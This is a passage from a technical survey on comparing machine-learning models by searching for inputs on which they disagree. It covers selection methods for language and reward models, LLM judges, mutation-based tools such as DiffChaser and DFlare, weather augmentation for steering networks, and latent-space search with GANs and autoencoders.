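The number of labels needed also grows quickly with the number of models. A competition among 50 models would take 36,750. Adding a twelfth classifier would take only 330 new labels, because the old ones remain valid.

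### The same method for language models

In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied the method to eight language models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-Pro. They tested knowledge of science, mathematical reasoning, writing and coding, with 30,000 prompts for each. For every pair of models and every skill, they selected the ten prompts on which the two answers were least similar, as measured by an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Thirteen postgraduates then chose the better answer or declared a tie. Feng and colleagues combined the resulting 280 comparisons per skill using the Elo rating system from chess.

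Ranking prompts by the answers alone produced near-repeats; four of the top ten writing prompts asked for poetry. Feng and colleagues therefore added a penalty for prompts that resemble those already selected. With the penalty, almost every prompt in the top ten set a different task. Choosing by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' probabilities produced even more repetition, with nine poetry prompts out of ten.

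As a check, they also compared the mathematics ranking of seven of the models with the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The two orders matched except that the last two models, with accuracies of 11.3% and 13.5%, were swapped. When they used ten random prompts per pair of models instead, the second-best model came fifth, and only 81 Elo points separated first from last, compared with 355 for the selected prompts. This is good evidence that selection makes better use of human time, though it covers only one skill, and the prompt pool was itself derived from GSM8K.

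Differing answers are a weaker sign of a problem in writing than in mathematics. Most of the selected writing prompts were open-ended, such as requests for a short story, and two good stories will differ. Raters tended to prefer the longer answer. GPT-4-Turbo, which ranked first, averaged 455 words, and ChatGLM3-6B, which ranked last, averaged 221. For prompts like these, the method finds differences of style, and the tester needs to decide whether they matter.

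Selection also saves less here than the number of labels suggests. Each model had to answer all 120,000 prompts, so the 1,120 comparisons required 960,000 answers. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on cheaper evaluation of language models and note that the cost of any such method must include the full scan of the pool. The scan costs almost nothing for a small classifier, but for a large language model that writes long answers, it may cost more than the human judges.

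Feng and colleagues' pool was also synthetic. They took 3,000 prompts per skill from existing benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them in ten rounds, partly so that the models under test could not have seen them in training. A company with its own users can instead use the real prompts they send. These arrive one at a time, so the tester has to decide whether to select each one as it comes, without ranking a whole pool.

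*Which LLM to pick?*, by Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), gives a method for that situation. All the models answer each incoming prompt. The method treats each answer in turn as correct and calculates how much the models' errors would then vary. If they would vary widely and the best model is still unclear, the method is likely to ask a human for a reference answer. It weights each reference answer by the inverse of the probability of requesting it, which corrects for the bias of selecting on disagreement. It never requests a reference when all the answers are identical. This loses nothing when the aim is to choose a model, because identical answers are equally right or wrong.

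In tests with over 130 models and ten datasets, Turrin and colleagues found the best model, or one close to it, with up to 71.67% fewer reference answers than competing methods. The datasets were public and covered tasks such as question answering, grammar correction and arithmetic, so it is unclear how well the method works on a company's own traffic.

### Reward models

Luo and colleagues used the same idea to compare ten reward models, which score how much people would like a response. They drew 1,000 prompts from a pool built from six benchmarks, again rewritten by machine, and collected five responses to each from a set of 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they selected the ten cases where the two models' preferences differed most. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judged which response was better in each of the 450 cases.

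The reward models agreed with the judge to very different degrees:

| Reward model | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7% |
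| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

The last model's rate does not show that it is worse than tossing a coin. In nearly every selected case, the two reward models prefer opposite responses and the judge must choose one, so the judge agrees with one model and disagrees with the other. The ten rates therefore have to average about 50%, however good or bad the models are, and they average 49.9%. They show how the models rank against these particular opponents on the cases where they differ most. Measuring how often a reward model is right in ordinary use requires a random sample of ordinary cases.

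The ranking differed considerably from that of RewardBench2, an established benchmark. The last-place model had done much better there, and Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate such models. Another possible explanation is that this model does well on typical cases and badly on extreme ones, in which case each ranking is accurate for a different kind of case. The difference could also come from the rescaling of scores, which lets a few outliers affect which cases the method selects.

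The selected cases gave stable rankings. When Luo and colleagues repeated the competition five times with different prompts and responses, most models kept their rank or moved to a neighbouring one. The ranks varied much more when they chose ten cases per pair at random. Five selected cases per pair gave almost the same ranking as 100.

They also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 cases selected and judged in this way. Its overall score on RewardBench2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. It improved in mathematics and in recognising ties but lost five points in one of the six categories. They give no result for fine-tuning on random cases, so the improvement may come just from more training data.

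### A language model as judge

Human judges would have been affordable for 450 cases, but they may not be with many models or frequent testing, and a language model is then the usual substitute. Luo and colleagues tested their language model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, on 200 selected cases. It agreed with two other language models on 95% and 96% of them, and with the majority verdict of three researchers on 94.5%. If that last rate held for all 450 cases, about 25 verdicts would differ from the researchers'. This matters little for the overall ranking but more for a single pair of models, where one verdict out of ten changes the win rate by ten points.

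Feng and colleagues decided against such judges because of their known biases towards responses in a certain position, longer responses and the judge's own writing, and their poor reliability in mathematics and specialist subjects. Bias is especially harmful here because the selected cases are those on which the models under test differ most. If two reward models differ mainly in how strongly they favour long answers, a judge biased towards long answers will side with the same model in almost every case.

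In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, two responses answer the question of what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both explain that a lemming might survive a short drop, that the others would not follow, and that a 1958 Disney film spread the myth of mass suicide. A reward model from the Skywork family preferred the shorter response, and the judge preferred the fuller one. Luo and colleagues count this as a failure of the reward model, which they describe as biased towards short answers, but a reader in a hurry might also prefer the shorter response.

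The form of the question also affects the result. Luo and colleagues' judge had to name response 1 or response 2, so it picked a winner even when both were equally good. Feng and colleagues allowed ties, and Wang and colleagues asked two yes-or-no questions, which also let the judge mark both models wrong. Since a third of the Flickr images had two right answers, a tester should let the judge answer "both" or "neither". Ling and colleagues recommend that people check a share of the judge's verdicts. They also note that using a judge often reduces only the human work, since the models still have to produce the answers.

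### Using past disagreements to shorten a benchmark

When running the models is the expensive step, a tester can use disagreements between older models to choose which inputs to run on a new one. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) did this for MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. It used the answers of 382 language models published before mid-January 2024 to find the 100 questions on which they disagreed most. A later model then answered only those 100, and a statistical predictor estimated its score on the whole benchmark. This reduced the computation needed to run the model by 99.3%.

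If every model gives the same answer to a question, a new model's answer to it probably gives no information about how good that model is. Rubinstein and colleagues prove a version of this. Under certain assumptions, the information that one answer gives about a model's score equals the spread of the models' answers to that question, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The estimates were off by 1.07 percentage points on average, and the estimated order of the models had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the true order. Measuring accuracy on 100 random questions gave an error of 3.45 points and a correlation of 0.916. But much of the gain came from the predictor, which compares the new model's pattern of answers with those of known models. With the same predictor and random questions, the error was 1.81 points, so selecting by disagreement accounts for about a third of the reduction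 in error.

Rubinstein and colleagues found that spreading the questions evenly over MMLU's 57 subjects made the estimates slightly worse. Feng and colleagues do penalize similar prompts, but their aim is different. Ten poetry prompts may be enough to rank two models correctly, but the tenth adds little for someone who wants to know the various ways in which a model fails.

The method needs answers from many earlier models. With 30, the rank correlation fell to 0.844, worse than scoring random questions directly. It also needs probabilities for a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't work for translations or summaries. Past disagreements may also predict new ones poorly. Ling and colleagues note that when models improve a lot, methods that rely on earlier models' answers can lose their advantage over random sampling. A tester comparing two new models could start with the questions on which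 the old models disagreed, but should add some random questions.

### What the pool leaves out

The big advantage of a pool is that its inputs are real, so nobody has to argue that they could occur. They still have to suit the model's use. Flickr photographs are realistic inputs for an app that sorts holiday pictures, but not for a hospital scanner or a warehouse robot. The best pool is a record of the inputs the model receives in use, and the rewritten prompts in the two language-model studies are not very close to this.

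Selection can only find inputs that someone has already collected. If the pool contains only red circles and blue squares, the shape model and the colour model will agree on every selected input, however large $k$ is.

Theory supports the intuition that a pool must cover every region where the models might differ. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) compares two learners trying to locate the boundary of a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat surface. One can request a label for any input it makes up, and the other only for inputs from a pool. Sharma proves that the second can manage with nearly as few labels if the data have some chance of falling in every direction, or directly opposite it, and never concentrate on a flat surface through the centre. But with three or more input dimensions, no pool size fixed in advance is enough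 for all such data. For any size, some data are so sparse in the places that matter that the learner needs about as many labels as if it had chosen inputs at random. Comparing two trained models is a slightly different problem, but the same difficulty arises. Two linear classifiers with slightly different boundaries disagree only in the narrow wedge between them, so a pool with no inputs in that wedge cannot reveal the disagreement.

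A pool is most likely to lack rare situations. Wang and colleagues suggest using MAD to find rare but fatal failures in self-driving cars, in all kinds of weather and road scenes, but this works only for scenes that a car has recorded. If a situation appears in one in a million photographs, a pool of 168,000 has an 85% chance of containing no example of it ($e^{-0.168} \approx 0.85$). A pool would need about three million photographs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

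## Altering existing inputs: augmentation, mutation and simulators

If a pool of road photographs contains no snow, a tester can add snow to one of them. Painting one of the blue squares red gives the red square on which the shape model and the colour model disagree. Altered inputs can show situations that nobody has recorded, and they stay fairly realistic as long as the changes are modest. But a search for disagreement tends to favour large changes, which can make the input unrealistic.

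### Transformations that keep the label

A label-preserving transformation changes an input but not its correct answer. For a photograph, it might be a small rotation or shift, a slight blur, a change in brightness, or added rain. For text, it is usually a paraphrase, such as changing "Can I return shoes I have worn?" to "Do you take back used shoes?" Developers also apply such transformations to training data to create more examples, which they call augmentation.

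An altered input can be used to compare two models even if the alteration changes its correct label, provided that a judge looks at the altered input. Suppose a tester turns a handwritten 6 upside down, and one model reads it as a 6 and the other as a 9. A judge who sees only the altered image will side with the second model. If the tester instead copies the original label to save money, the second model's correct answer will count as an error.

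Small edits to text, such as dropping "not" or replacing "30 days" with "60 days", can change the correct answer. A tester should compare how often paraphrasing changes a model's answers against the same-model baseline.

### The search loop

Most methods in this family repeat the same steps:

1. Take a seed input on which the models agree.
2. Apply a randomly chosen transformation, which software testers call a mutation.
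3. Run both models on the result and save it if their outputs differ.
4. Otherwise, keep the altered input if it scores higher than the best one so far, and go back to step 2.

Researchers developed much of this black-box loop to compare a model with its compressed copy, which takes less memory because it stores each weight in fewer bits (quantization), drops small weights (pruning) or is a smaller network trained to imitate the original (distillation). The two rarely disagree on ordinary test images. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists two digit classifiers that disagreed with their 8-bit copies on 9 and 5 of 10,000 test images, so random sampling would take about 1,100 to 2,000 images to find one disagreement.

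### DiffChaser

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DiffChaser*, reasoned that a model and its compressed copy have nearly the same decision boundary, so inputs on which they disagree must lie between the two boundaries and close to both. The tool therefore searches for inputs near a model's boundary by trying to minimize the gap between its two highest logits, the raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities.

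DiffChaser uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidates by selection and recombination. It starts with 1,000 copies of the seed image, each with different random noise, and runs the models on all of them. If the models agree on every copy, it keeps the best copy and replaces the others. For each replacement, it picks two copies with small gaps, swaps some of their pixel values, and sets a few random pixels to random values. When the tester can read both models' logits, DiffChaser uses half of the candidates to search for images that confuse one model and half for images that confuse the other. Every pixel must stay within a fixed distance of its value in the seed. The mutations are random, and the choice of which copies to recombine guides the search.

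Xie and colleagues compared three networks with copies in which they had reduced 1%, 50% or 100% of the weights from 32 to 16 bits. They searched from 100 seed inputs, for up to two minutes each. DiffChaser found an input on which the original and the copy disagreed for every seed when at least half the weights had changed, and for 82% to 95% of seeds when only 1% had. DeepXplore, which uses gradients, succeeded for at most 21% of seeds.

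Xie and colleagues then converted the networks for phones with TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, the usual tools for Android and iOS. Even without compression, conversion produced disagreements for 4% to 18% of seeds with TensorFlow Lite and 85% to 100% with Core ML. They suspect implementation faults or differences in how the platforms round numbers.

*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) mostly supports the assumption about undecided inputs. It reports that disagreements between a model and its quantized copy usually occur on inputs where the model is unsure. The exceptions, where the original model was highly confident, came only from TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit compression. DiffChaser's score steers the search away from such inputs.

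DiffChaser also does not measure the difference between the two models until it has found a disagreement. *DiverGet* (2022) compares a rival search method with DiffChaser on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. The rival found more disagreements and succeeded on more seeds. Which tool found its first disagreement sooner depended on the network.

### DFlare

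Tian, Zhang and colleagues built DFlare to get the same result with far fewer runs of the models. It follows the four-step loop with a single image at a time. Its six mutations are random pixel changes, two kinds of noise and three kinds of blur, all taken from DiffChaser. For an image $x$ on which the original model and the compressed copy still agree, the score is

$$H(x) = \frac{|p_f(x) - p_g(x)|}{\delta} + O(x), \qquad \delta = 0.001.$$

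Here $p_f(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to their shared top label. The novelty term $O(x)$ is 1 if the models' full lists of probabilities are unlike any pair seen earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. Novelty therefore adds as much to the score as a gap of 0.001. Suppose the best image so far has a gap of 0.0300 and no new outputs, so it scores 30. An image with a gap of 0.0295 and new outputs scores 30.5 and replaces it. If the gap were 0.0285, the new image would score 29.5 and DFlare would discard it.

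To choose the next mutation, DFlare records how often each one has raised the score and ranks them by success rate. It then proposes a mutation at random and accepts it with probability

$$(1-p)^{\,k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}},$$

where $k$ is the mutation's place in the ranking and $p$ is one divided by the number of mutations. A mutation that ranks at least as high as the last one always passes. With six mutations, going from the best to the worst has a probability of $(5/6)^5 \approx 0.40$, so the preference is mild. Replacing it with a purely random choice raised the number of queries by only 5% on average, where one query runs both models on one image.

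The novelty term matters far more. The table shows the share of seeds for which each search succeeded and the average number of queries it needed, for three networks and their quantized copies.

| Network | DFlare | DFlare without novelty | DiffChaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 100%, 117 queries | 39%, 7,422 queries | 99.7%, 6,041 queries |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 100%, 30 queries | 100%, 204 queries | 99.8%, 2,324 queries |
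| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 100%, 19 queries | 87%, 254 queries | 21%, 1,702 queries |

This is probably because two nearly identical models give almost the same probabilities for any clear image, so the gap between them does little to guide the search. The novelty term keeps the search going. Across all 21 model pairs, DFlare succeeded on every seed and averaged 25 queries and half a second, compared with 3,643 queries and 52 seconds for DiffChaser.

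A 100% success rate doesn't show how much two models differ, because for every test image they agreed on, DFlare found an altered version they disagreed on. The number of queries it needed may be more useful. When Tian and colleagues altered between 10% and 50% of a network's weights at random, DFlare needed fewer queries the more weights they altered. They then pruned a different layer in each of thirteen copies of one network. All the copies were within 0.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, but disagreements were much harder to find for the copies pruned in the last layers, so Tian and colleagues recommend choosing one of those.

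DFlare's main weakness for collecting test cases is that it stops at the first disagreement for each seed image, so 500 seed images give at most 500 inputs. A tester can run it again with a different random seed, but the new image may expose the same fault as the old one.

### DRfuzz

Hanmo You and colleagues (2023) built DRfuzz to compare a model with its updated version. It mutates labelled seeds to find negative flips. It prioritises mutations that lead to new kinds of fault, so it suits collecting varied failures better than a search that stops at the first one. A generative model filters out altered images that look too unlike the training data. Because DRfuzz copies each seed's label to the altered images, a transformation that changes the correct label produces a false fault.

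All three tools depend on their seeds, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider the main limit of mutation methods. Their own generative search found four times as many disagreement inputs as DRfuzz on the same budget.

### Why ordinary adversarial examples don't help

Adversarial examples are altered inputs, but they are designed to fool a single model and may not make two models disagree. Tian, Zhang and colleagues used two standard attacks on digit images and compared three compressed models with their originals. On average, only 18.6 of 10,000 adversarial examples were disagreement inputs, compared with the 5 to 9 per 10,000 unaltered test digits mentioned earlier.

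An attack pushes an image across the original model's decision boundary. The compressed copy has almost the same boundary, so the image usually crosses that one too, and both models make the same mistake. This result is weak evidence about two models with different designs or training data, whose boundaries may be much further apart.

The same kind of small change works much better when the search aims at the difference between the models. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that repeatedly perturbs an input to widen the gap between two models' predictions. In the paper's comparison with two gradient-based tools, only this method succeeded in every case. The inputs it finds may still be speckled images like those gradient search finds, because using only the models' outputs does not make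 a change realistic.

### Combining transformations and adding weather

Real cameras tilt, get wet and face the sun, which pixel noise does not reproduce. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017, a separate group from DFlare's) tested three networks that steer a car from camera images, using nine transformations: brightness, contrast, shift, scaling, shear, rotation, blur, and fog and rain made with Photoshop filters.

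DeepTest stacks two randomly chosen transformations at a time. It keeps the new image if it activates neurons that no earlier image activated, and it tries the successful transformations again first. This requires access to the inside of the networks, but a tester who has only the outputs could keep images that raise the disagreement score instead. DeepTest judges each network against the human driver's steering angle for the original photograph. An altered photograph counts as a suspected error if

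$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 > \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the human's angle, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered photograph, $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's average squared error on the originals, and the tester chooses $\lambda$. The tolerance is necessary because there is no single correct angle. A mean squared error of 0.06, which is typical of these networks, corresponds to about 6 degrees of steering. Two steering networks will therefore nearly always give slightly different numbers, and a tester who compares them needs a similar threshold.

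DeepTest found thousands of suspected errors, including one where a network steered differently on the same road once rain had been added to the picture. This is an inconsistency within one network, but running all three networks on the same altered pictures would reveal disagreements between models wherever only some of them changed their steering.

In *DCT*, Wang, Ge and colleagues applied two to five of six transformations in a row and counted the images on which one of three networks disagreed with the others. Using five transformations instead of two found 4.5 times as many disagreements on digits and 2.7 times as many on ImageNet photographs, but the search took ten times as long on digits and 2.7 times as long on ImageNet. The extra transformations therefore found no more disagreements per second on photographs and fewer on digits, and they made each image less like the original.

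*DeepRoad* (2018) describes a tool that adds snow and rain to road scenes with a generative adversarial network (GAN), because a filter that draws the same streaks over every photograph imitates rain poorly. In a GAN, one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The researchers trained the GAN on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to transform ordinary road scenes. The resulting images exposed thousands of inconsistent steering decisions in three networks from the same driving competition.

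*Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a survey of simulation for automated driving, reports the argument for using a GAN, which is that if an altered picture looks wrong, nobody can tell whether the fault lies with the car or with the tool that made the picture. Comparing two models doesn't solve this, because one may be more sensitive than the other to an artefact of the fog filter. A GAN makes such artefacts less obvious, but it can also blur or remove a lane marking. The best check is a small set of real photographs of the same weather. If the models disagree much more often on generated snow than on real snow, the generator is a likely cause.

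### How strong a transformation should be

Strong augmentation can remove information a person would need to answer correctly. DeepTest added up to 100 to the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. At 100, everything brighter than 155 turns pure white, so a white truck in front of a bright sky disappears. If a model then drives on, a person shown the same image could not have avoided the mistake either.

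For that reason, DeepTest discarded a transformation at a given strength if it moved the network's average error too far from its error on the original photographs:

$$|\mathrm{MSE}_{(\text{trans},\,\text{param})} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}| \leq \epsilon.$$

This rule requires no human labels, but it uses the model under test to decide which tests are fair. If moderate rain made a network fail on every photograph, the rule would discard the rain tests and hide the failure.

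Letting people set the limit on transformation strength before the search begins is safer. A tester can take 100 seeds from all classes, apply one transformation at increasing strengths, and ask people who have not seen the originals to label the results, with "unclear" as an option. The limit is the last strength before any label changes or becomes unclear, or the greatest strength that occurs in actual use, whichever is lower. If none of the 100 labels changes, the true rate of changed labels is probably below about 3%.

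The rotation limit for a digit should be below the first angle at which it becomes hard to read, so it should differ between digits. A 0 stays readable at almost any angle. An 8 on its side looks like an infinity sign, so its limit should be below 90 degrees even though it is an 8 again at 180. A 6 becomes hard to read well before 90 degrees and is a 9 at 180. If the tester wants one limit for all ten digits, it has to be the lowest of their individual limits.

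The limit must also apply to the total change from the seed, since each round of the loop starts from the last altered image. Ten rotations of 18 degrees turn a 6 into a 9, even if every digit is still readable after a single rotation. Twenty-five rounds of independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 2% of the brightness range, add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 10% ($2\% \times \sqrt{25}$). DiffChaser limits the total change to each pixel. DFlare requires only that pixel values stay between 0 and 255, so that the image can be displayed, and its novelty term rewards moving further away.

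### Changing described features instead of pixels

A different approach is to describe an input by a few meaningful quantities and have a program draw it. DeepHyperion, by Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), represents a handwritten digit as a set of curves and changes it by moving their control points. Small moves alter the stroke slightly and keep its edges clean. For driving, it represents a road as a series of points along its centre and has a simulated car drive along it.

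DeepHyperion also measures features of each result, such as the boldness and slant of a digit, and arranges the results in a grid. In each cell, it keeps the input that brings the model closest to failure. DeepHyperion tests a single model, but the grid would show where two models differ if it scored inputs by disagreement instead. A tester could then report, for example, that the models disagree mostly on thin digits that lean left, which is more useful to a developer than a set of unexplained images. The grid also prevents the search from returning many versions of the same digit.

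However, someone has to write the description, and it covers only the variations its author thought of. Curves work for digits and splines for roads, but nobody has a short list of numbers that can describe photographs of dogs. Changing the description can also change the correct label, because moving one control point far enough closes the loop of a 5 and makes it a 6.

Driving simulators extend the idea to whole scenes. A tester can set the weather, the sun's position, the road and the traffic, and can include situations too dangerous to stage. The simulator records where every lane and vehicle is, so the tester can often use its data to judge the models' outputs without extra work. But simulated images differ from camera images, and two models may disagree only because one handles computer graphics better. *Exiting the Simulation* describes GANs that make simulated images look more realistic,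 which reduces this problem but brings back the risk that the GAN alters the scene.

In a simulator, a model's decisions change its later inputs. If two models steer slightly differently on the first image, they will receive different images from then on. A tester should therefore compare results such as leaving the lane or hitting something, and compare individual steering angles only on identical images.

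Recent generative models can supply the features without a hand-built description. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses one whose internal numbers each control roughly one visible attribute. The method changes one attribute at a time and uses a second model, which takes both images and text, to identify what changed and whether it matters to the task. For a classifier that detects glasses, adding or removing the glasses should change the answer, but altering the eyebrows or the sunlight should not. The tests found cases where such irrelevant changes altered the answer.

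Chen and colleagues test one model, but the distinction is just as useful for comparing two. If only one of two models changes its answer when the eyebrows change, the tester knows what that model wrongly relies on. The separation is imperfect, though, because removing the glasses may also change the nearby shading, and the method then ignores the smaller change.

### Choosing which part of the input to change

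Most mutations affect the whole image, although a model's answer may depend mainly on one part. BayesWarp, the tool in Duan, Che and Yang's *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026), focuses on that part. It uses a saliency map to estimate how much each pixel influences the answer, draws boxes around the most influential pixels, and merges boxes that overlap or lie close together. It changes only pixels inside these boxes, up to a set share of the image. It divides the area into a coarse grid and changes the brightness of each cell, smoothing the edges between cells, so that it searches over a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

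BayesWarp chooses each change using a statistical model that predicts every candidate's score and how uncertain that prediction is. It picks the candidate with the highest $\mu + \kappa\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain candidates. It keeps searching after the first failure and then moves on to another wrong label, so one seed can yield several different failures. Duan and colleagues report that, on six networks, it found more failures, and more varied ones, than other tools did with the same number of mutations.

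BayesWarp tests a single model and needs access to its internals to find the region of the image to change. Its search for the next change uses only the model's probabilities, so a black-box version for two models mainly needs another way to find the region. One option is to cover each patch of the image in turn and record how much the gap between the two models' outputs changes. With a 7 by 7 grid, this takes 49 queries per seed, about twice what DFlare needs on average for its whole search, so it would be worthwhile only for pairs of models whose disagreements are hard to find or for testers who want many inputs from each seed.

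Restricting changes to the important region also makes the correct label more likely to change, because that region usually contains the object. For example, altering the strokes of a 5 can turn it into a 6. People setting the strength limit should therefore look at images changed in that region, since a limit based on changes spread over the whole image may be too high.

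## Searching a generative model's latent space without gradients

A tester who rotates or blurs photographs has to limit each transformation to keep the images realistic. Searching a generative model's latent space removes most of the need for these limits, because the model is trained to produce realistic images. The tester needs only the outputs of the models under test to decide which latent points to keep, so the search can use random sampling or a genetic algorithm instead of gradients.

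### Why the images stay plausible

A small move in the latent space usually turns one digit into another, whereas a random change to the pixels only adds speckle. A variational autoencoder gets this property from its training. The encoder turns each image into a small cloud of points, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from a random point in that cloud, so neighbouring points decode to similar images. A penalty also pulls all the clouds towards one bell-shaped distribution around the origin, which leaves few gaps between them.

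A GAN's generator receives random lists of numbers during training, and competing with a second network, the discriminator, pushes it to return a plausible image for any list it is likely to receive. GANs often produce more realistic images than variational autoencoders, but they have no encoder, so a tester who wants to start from a particular photograph needs another way to find its latent numbers.

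Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, showed what the latent space does by blending two digits, $x_0$ and $x_1$. With $E$ as the encoder and $D$ as the decoder, the halfway points are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad D\big(\tfrac{1}{2}E(x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}E(x_1)\big).$$

The first is one digit printed faintly over the other. The second is usually a single shape, somewhere between the two.

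Latent vectors far outside the region that training covered can decode to nonsense. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) therefore reset any latent value outside the range observed in training to the nearest end of that range. They found in preliminary experiments that this was essential for generating valid images.

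### Natural adversarial examples

An early method of this kind came from Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They objected that the usual adversarial noise is something a classifier is unlikely to meet in use. They trained a GAN on unlabelled data and then trained another network, the inverter $I$, to find the latent numbers for a given image. With $G$ as the generator and $f$ as the classifier, they look for the nearest latent point that changes the classifier's answer on an image $x$:

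$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z}\, \lVert z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x).$$

The search samples 5,000 random points within a small distance of $I(x)$, decodes them and runs the classifier on each. If no answer changes, it increases the distance by 0.01 and samples again. Otherwise, it keeps the closest point that changed the answer. A faster version, which starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, took about a quarter of the time. Both versions use far more queries than DFlare's average of 25.

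The altered digits look like handwriting. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, a small neural network with 98.7% accuracy, read it as a 3. A random forest with 90.5% accuracy changed its answers on images that often looked closer to the originals than LeNet's did, and Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that the random forest was less robust.

To compare two models, a tester can replace the condition with $f_A(G(z)) \neq f_B(G(z))$. The original condition can also produce inputs on which the models disagree. Suppose the models agree on the seed, and model A's answer first changes at a distance of 0.5 while B's first changes at 1.5. The models then disagree on the image where A's answer first changes.

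The condition does not guarantee that an image's original label stays correct. On photographs of churches and towers, the search made the classifier label churches as towers by sharpening a roof, narrowing a building or replacing a tree with a tower. In the last case, the new label may be right, so a judge comparing two models should ignore the original one.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to sentences, using an autoencoder that turns text into numbers and back. In one test, classifiers had to decide whether the statement "The man is walking his dog" follows from a sentence about a man grilling. One classifier correctly found a contradiction, but when the search changed the statement to "The man is walking by the dog", it classified the statement as following from the sentence. In a translation system, changing "a dim restaurant" to "a living room" removed the verb "eating" from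 the German output. Modern language models write fluent variations directly, so testers have less need for a special latent space for text.

### SINVAD

SINVAD, the tool built by Kang and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, so it can encode a seed image directly. It adds random noise to the seed's latent numbers to create a group of candidates and improves them with a genetic algorithm. It can also search on two classifiers at once. If $x_0$ is the seed, $c$ is the label that model B gives it, and $p_A(x)[c]$ and $p_B(x)[c]$ are the probabilities that the models give to $c$ on a new image $x$, the search minimises

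$$\big(2 + p_A(x)[c] - p_B(x)[c]\big)\,\lVert E(x) - E(x_0) \rVert$$

over the images to which A gives some label other than $c$. The second factor keeps the image close to the seed. The first lies between 1 and 3, and it is smallest when A has abandoned the label and B is sure of it.

Suppose one candidate is at a distance of 4 from the seed, and A and B give it probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Its score is $1.2 \times 4 = 4.8$. Another candidate is at a distance of 3, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and its score is $1.9 \times 3 = 5.7$. The search selects the first candidate because its score is lower. It is further from the seed, but the models differ more on it.

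The rule compares A's answer on the new image with B's answer on the old one, so an image still qualifies if both models switch from 4 to 9, even though they agree. The tester should therefore run both models on every result. Kang and colleagues tried the search on photographs of house numbers, with a nine-layer network and a larger standard one. They show a few example images but give no counts. They sensibly suggest looking for features that many of these images share. If many have grey backgrounds, for example, one of the networks probably handles grey backgrounds badly.

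In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) later tested whether people find images from the latent space realistic. They took 100 seed images of digits and 100 of letters and moved each to a classifier's decision boundary, once with SINVAD and once with each of two standard pixel attacks. About 300 people per dataset rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled the two classes on either side of the boundary. Of the three images made from each seed, SINVAD's was the most confusing for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters. The two ratings for SINVAD's digits added up to 6.12 on average, against 6.24 for real digits, so people did not see them as meaningless shapes.

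Kang and colleagues count the confusion as a success, because a pixel attack can reach the decision boundary by adding noise that people ignore, while a latent search has to change the digit itself. The confusion is partly a problem for a tester comparing models, since a disagreement on an ambiguous image doesn't show that either model is wrong. A latent search that stops as soon as the models' answers differ will find many such images. The search should continue until both models are confident, or people should remove the ambiguous images afterwards.

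In the later study, Kang and colleagues also used SINVAD to try to turn images of one class into images that a classifier assigns to another, and counted how often this succeeded for each pair of classes. When they deliberately mislabelled up to 10% of the digits in one pair of classes, the success rate correlated more strongly with the amount of mislabelling (0.88) than the test error did (0.53). A tester could compare two models by making the same attempts on both and looking for pairs of classes where the attempts succeed much more often on one model.

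### How DiffGAN breeds images

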